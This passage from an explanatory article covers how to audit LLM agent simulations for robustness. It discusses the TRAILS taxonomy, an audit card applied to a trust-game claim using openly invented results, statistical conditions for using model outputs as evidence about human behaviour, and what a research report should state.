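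*State of What Art?*, an early call for testing with many prompts, proposes choosing how to combine results across paraphrases based on the purpose of the evaluation. An average helps predict typical behaviour. For a safety test, the highest violation rate across paraphrases may matter more, since users will write prompts the evaluators never tried.

Some behaviour survives rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests whether models deal with a living being or an object first. Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrased the prompts, under instructions to keep the numbers and option order and to add no hazards or moral rules. Across 262 pairs of prompts, none of the four models shifted reliably. The paper concludes only that the behaviour is robust to these rewrites, and such a test can't support a broader conclusion.

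### The TRAILS scheme

Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations) to help researchers decide what to vary. It separates changes to a simulation's design from changes to how the prompt presents that design. Design changes have three levels.

| Kind of change | What researchers can vary |
|---|---|
| Design, agent level | The model, the content of the persona, beliefs and reasoning, memory |
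| Design, interaction level | Who interacts and when, the available actions, interventions such as moderation |
| Design, system level | The network, the rules of the platform, the size and make-up of the population |
| Presentation | Layout, order of instructions, wording, how the prompt shows past events, who speaks first |

Replacing a selfish persona with a generous one changes the design, while turning the same persona from a paragraph into a list changes only its presentation. Changes in wording are harder to classify. Ye and colleagues give "Left" and "Democrat" as an example of alternative persona wording, but many people on the American left do not consider themselves Democrats.

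Researchers must therefore also decide whether a change is relevant to the claim. In their follow-up paper, Ye and colleagues call a change relevant if human studies or established theory give it a meaningful counterpart in the situation being simulated. Irrelevant changes serve as control perturbations. If they alter the conclusion, then the conclusion depends on how the researchers built the simulation. Relevant changes may alter the result for good reasons, and they show where the claim holds.

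### Applying the audit card to a claim about trust

The scheme comes with an audit card, a five-step procedure for checking one claim. The example below uses invented results to apply it to an agent in a trust game.

1. **State the claim.** With no assigned goal, the agent sends at least $1 more of its $10 in the trust game than in a matching dictator game.
2. **Classify the changes.** A new layout and a full paraphrase affect only the presentation and should not matter. The partner's record is part of the design and should matter.
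3. **Fix the test in advance.** The claim survives a change if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is above $1. The researchers also choose the model, the versions and the number of runs.
4. **Report the results.** The table gives the difference under each version.
5. **Limit the claim.** The researchers choose one of four verdicts.

| Version | Should it matter? | Extra money sent in the trust game |
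|---|---|---|
| Original | – | $2.10 ± $0.30 |
| Persona as a list | No | $1.90 ± $0.30 |
| Full paraphrase | No | $1.80 ± $0.30 |
| Partner usually returned half | Yes | $2.80 ± $0.30 |
| Partner never returned anything | Yes | $0.10 ± $0.30 |

The verdict is "scope-limited" because the claim holds for only some partners. If the difference had fallen to $0.20 when the persona became a list, the verdict would be "implementation-sensitive". If the paraphrase had given a difference of $1.80 ± $1.20, the true difference could be above or below $1, and the verdict would be "inconclusive". The verdict would be "robust" if the claim had held under every change and the tests had been broad and precise enough.

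This example also shows a weakness of the card. A sensible player should stop sending extra money to a partner who never returns any. An agent that kept sending $2 extra would get the better verdict, "robust", although its behaviour would be worse evidence of trust. Researchers can fix this by stating the expected change in the claim, for example that the difference is at least $1 with an unknown partner and close to zero with one who never returns money.

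Ye and colleagues' own audits show why the third step matters. They judged the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably to be implementation-sensitive. In the first paper, they judged the claim that their social network produces an echo chamber to be scope-limited, because the share of responses within groups crossed 50% as the network became more like-minded. In the follow-up, they judged the same claim inconclusive, because changes in the strength of the pattern did not show whether it had crossed a specified threshold for an echo chamber. Choosing and justifying a threshold beforehand would have settled what counted as one.

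### When simulations count as evidence about people

A claim can pass every audit and still be false of people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses what else researchers need before they can use simulations as evidence about human behaviour.

A common approach is to show that a model matches people in some experiments and then trust it in related ones. Hullman and colleagues consider this useful for exploration but too weak for testing hypotheses. In the largest comparison they cite, of 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A model with both rates would show an effect about equally often whether or not people had shown one, so its positive results would be uninformative. However,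 both figures are maximums, and some of the human experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect.

A model's answers can replace people's without correction only if two conditions hold. One is that the scenarios researchers want to draw conclusions about are absent from the model's training data. Otherwise, its success on published experiments may overstate its success on new ones. Of 53 studies in a review by Anthis and colleagues, only one compared models with people on new scenarios.

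The other condition is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity of interest. Suppose a model overstates the share of people who choose the certain programme by 5 points when the disease problem mentions lives saved, and understates it by 5 points when it mentions deaths. Its average error is zero, but its bias effect is 10 points too large. In general,

error in the bias effect = error in condition 1 − error in condition 2

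so researchers have to check the errors separately in each condition. High accuracy is not enough. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

If the second condition fails, researchers can use human answers to correct the simulation. They collect answers from a sample of people, have the model predict those same answers, and have it predict the answers of a much larger group of similar people. One estimate of the population average is

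people's average − λ × (predicted average for the same people − predicted average for the larger group)

where λ controls how much weight the predictions get. Say 60% of 200 people choose the certain programme, while the model predicts 70% for them and 72% for 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60 − (70 − 72) = 62%. The model's 10-point error cancels out, and its predictions adjust only for the difference between the two groups. The gains so far are modest. In one application, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions.

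This method estimates what people do, so it cannot show whether an agent has a bias of its own. Direct comparisons between agents and people can also mislead. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg found that biases in how the options were presented confounded earlier conclusions about how well models' moral judgements match people's.

Researchers who try many prompts and report only the best match will also overstate how closely the model matches people. Hullman and colleagues describe a remedy that works even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. Researchers first define a full set of scenarios, such as every combination of several stakes and group sizes, and draw a random sample for people to answer. They use one part of the sample to choose the prompt and the other to measure how well the model predicts people's answers with that prompt.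 The measured accuracy then applies to the whole set, but not to scenarios outside it.

### Objections to audits

Some researchers object that every method is sensitive to its details, including experiments with people. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have routine ways of dealing with this. In a multiverse analysis, for instance, social scientists analyse the same data in every reasonable way and report how much the conclusion varies. It is also still a problem if an agent responds strongly to a new layout that barely affects people.

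The number of simulations required is a more serious problem. Ye and colleagues tested three persona formats, three descriptions of the game and four ways of showing its history. Running every combination 30 times on four models would take 4,320 simulations. Changing one feature at a time takes 960, but misses effects that appear only in combination. Ye and colleagues suggest a modest audit for simulations that only generate hypotheses, a stronger one for those used to explain why a pattern arises, and the strongest for those used to advise on policy.

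Researchers could start with fewer simulations by drawing a new combination of prompt features at random for each run. Thirty runs on each of four models would take 120 simulations, the same number as testing a single prompt, and would show how much the results vary across prompts. These runs would be too few to identify which feature was responsible, but researchers would need to test individual features only if the variation was large.

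A third objection is that agents should respond to context, so an audit might penalise them for behaving sensibly. In principle, an audit can avoid this by distinguishing relevant changes from irrelevant ones, but researchers may disagree about which are which. Ye and colleagues consider the description of a game relevant to cooperation and the layout of a persona irrelevant. Human data can settle such disagreements when the claim is that agents resemble people, but the data matter less when a company wants to know whether an agent is safe to deploy. For example, a trading agent should not break the law because of its employer's name, regardless of what people would do.

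### What a report should state

A report on an agent's bias or trust should state:

- the exact model, its settings, and whether it reasoned before answering
- the full prompts, including the persona, the history and any instructions for a judge
- the claim, and the result that would have counted against it, both fixed in advance
- the effect under each version of the prompt, with the number of runs and the uncertainty, and for trust the result of a matching dictator game
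- which changes should affect the result and why, including at least one that should make the effect disappear
- the share of refusals and unreadable answers in each condition, and how the researchers counted them
- how people answered the same versions, or that no such data exist
- which models, wordings and situations the researchers did not test.
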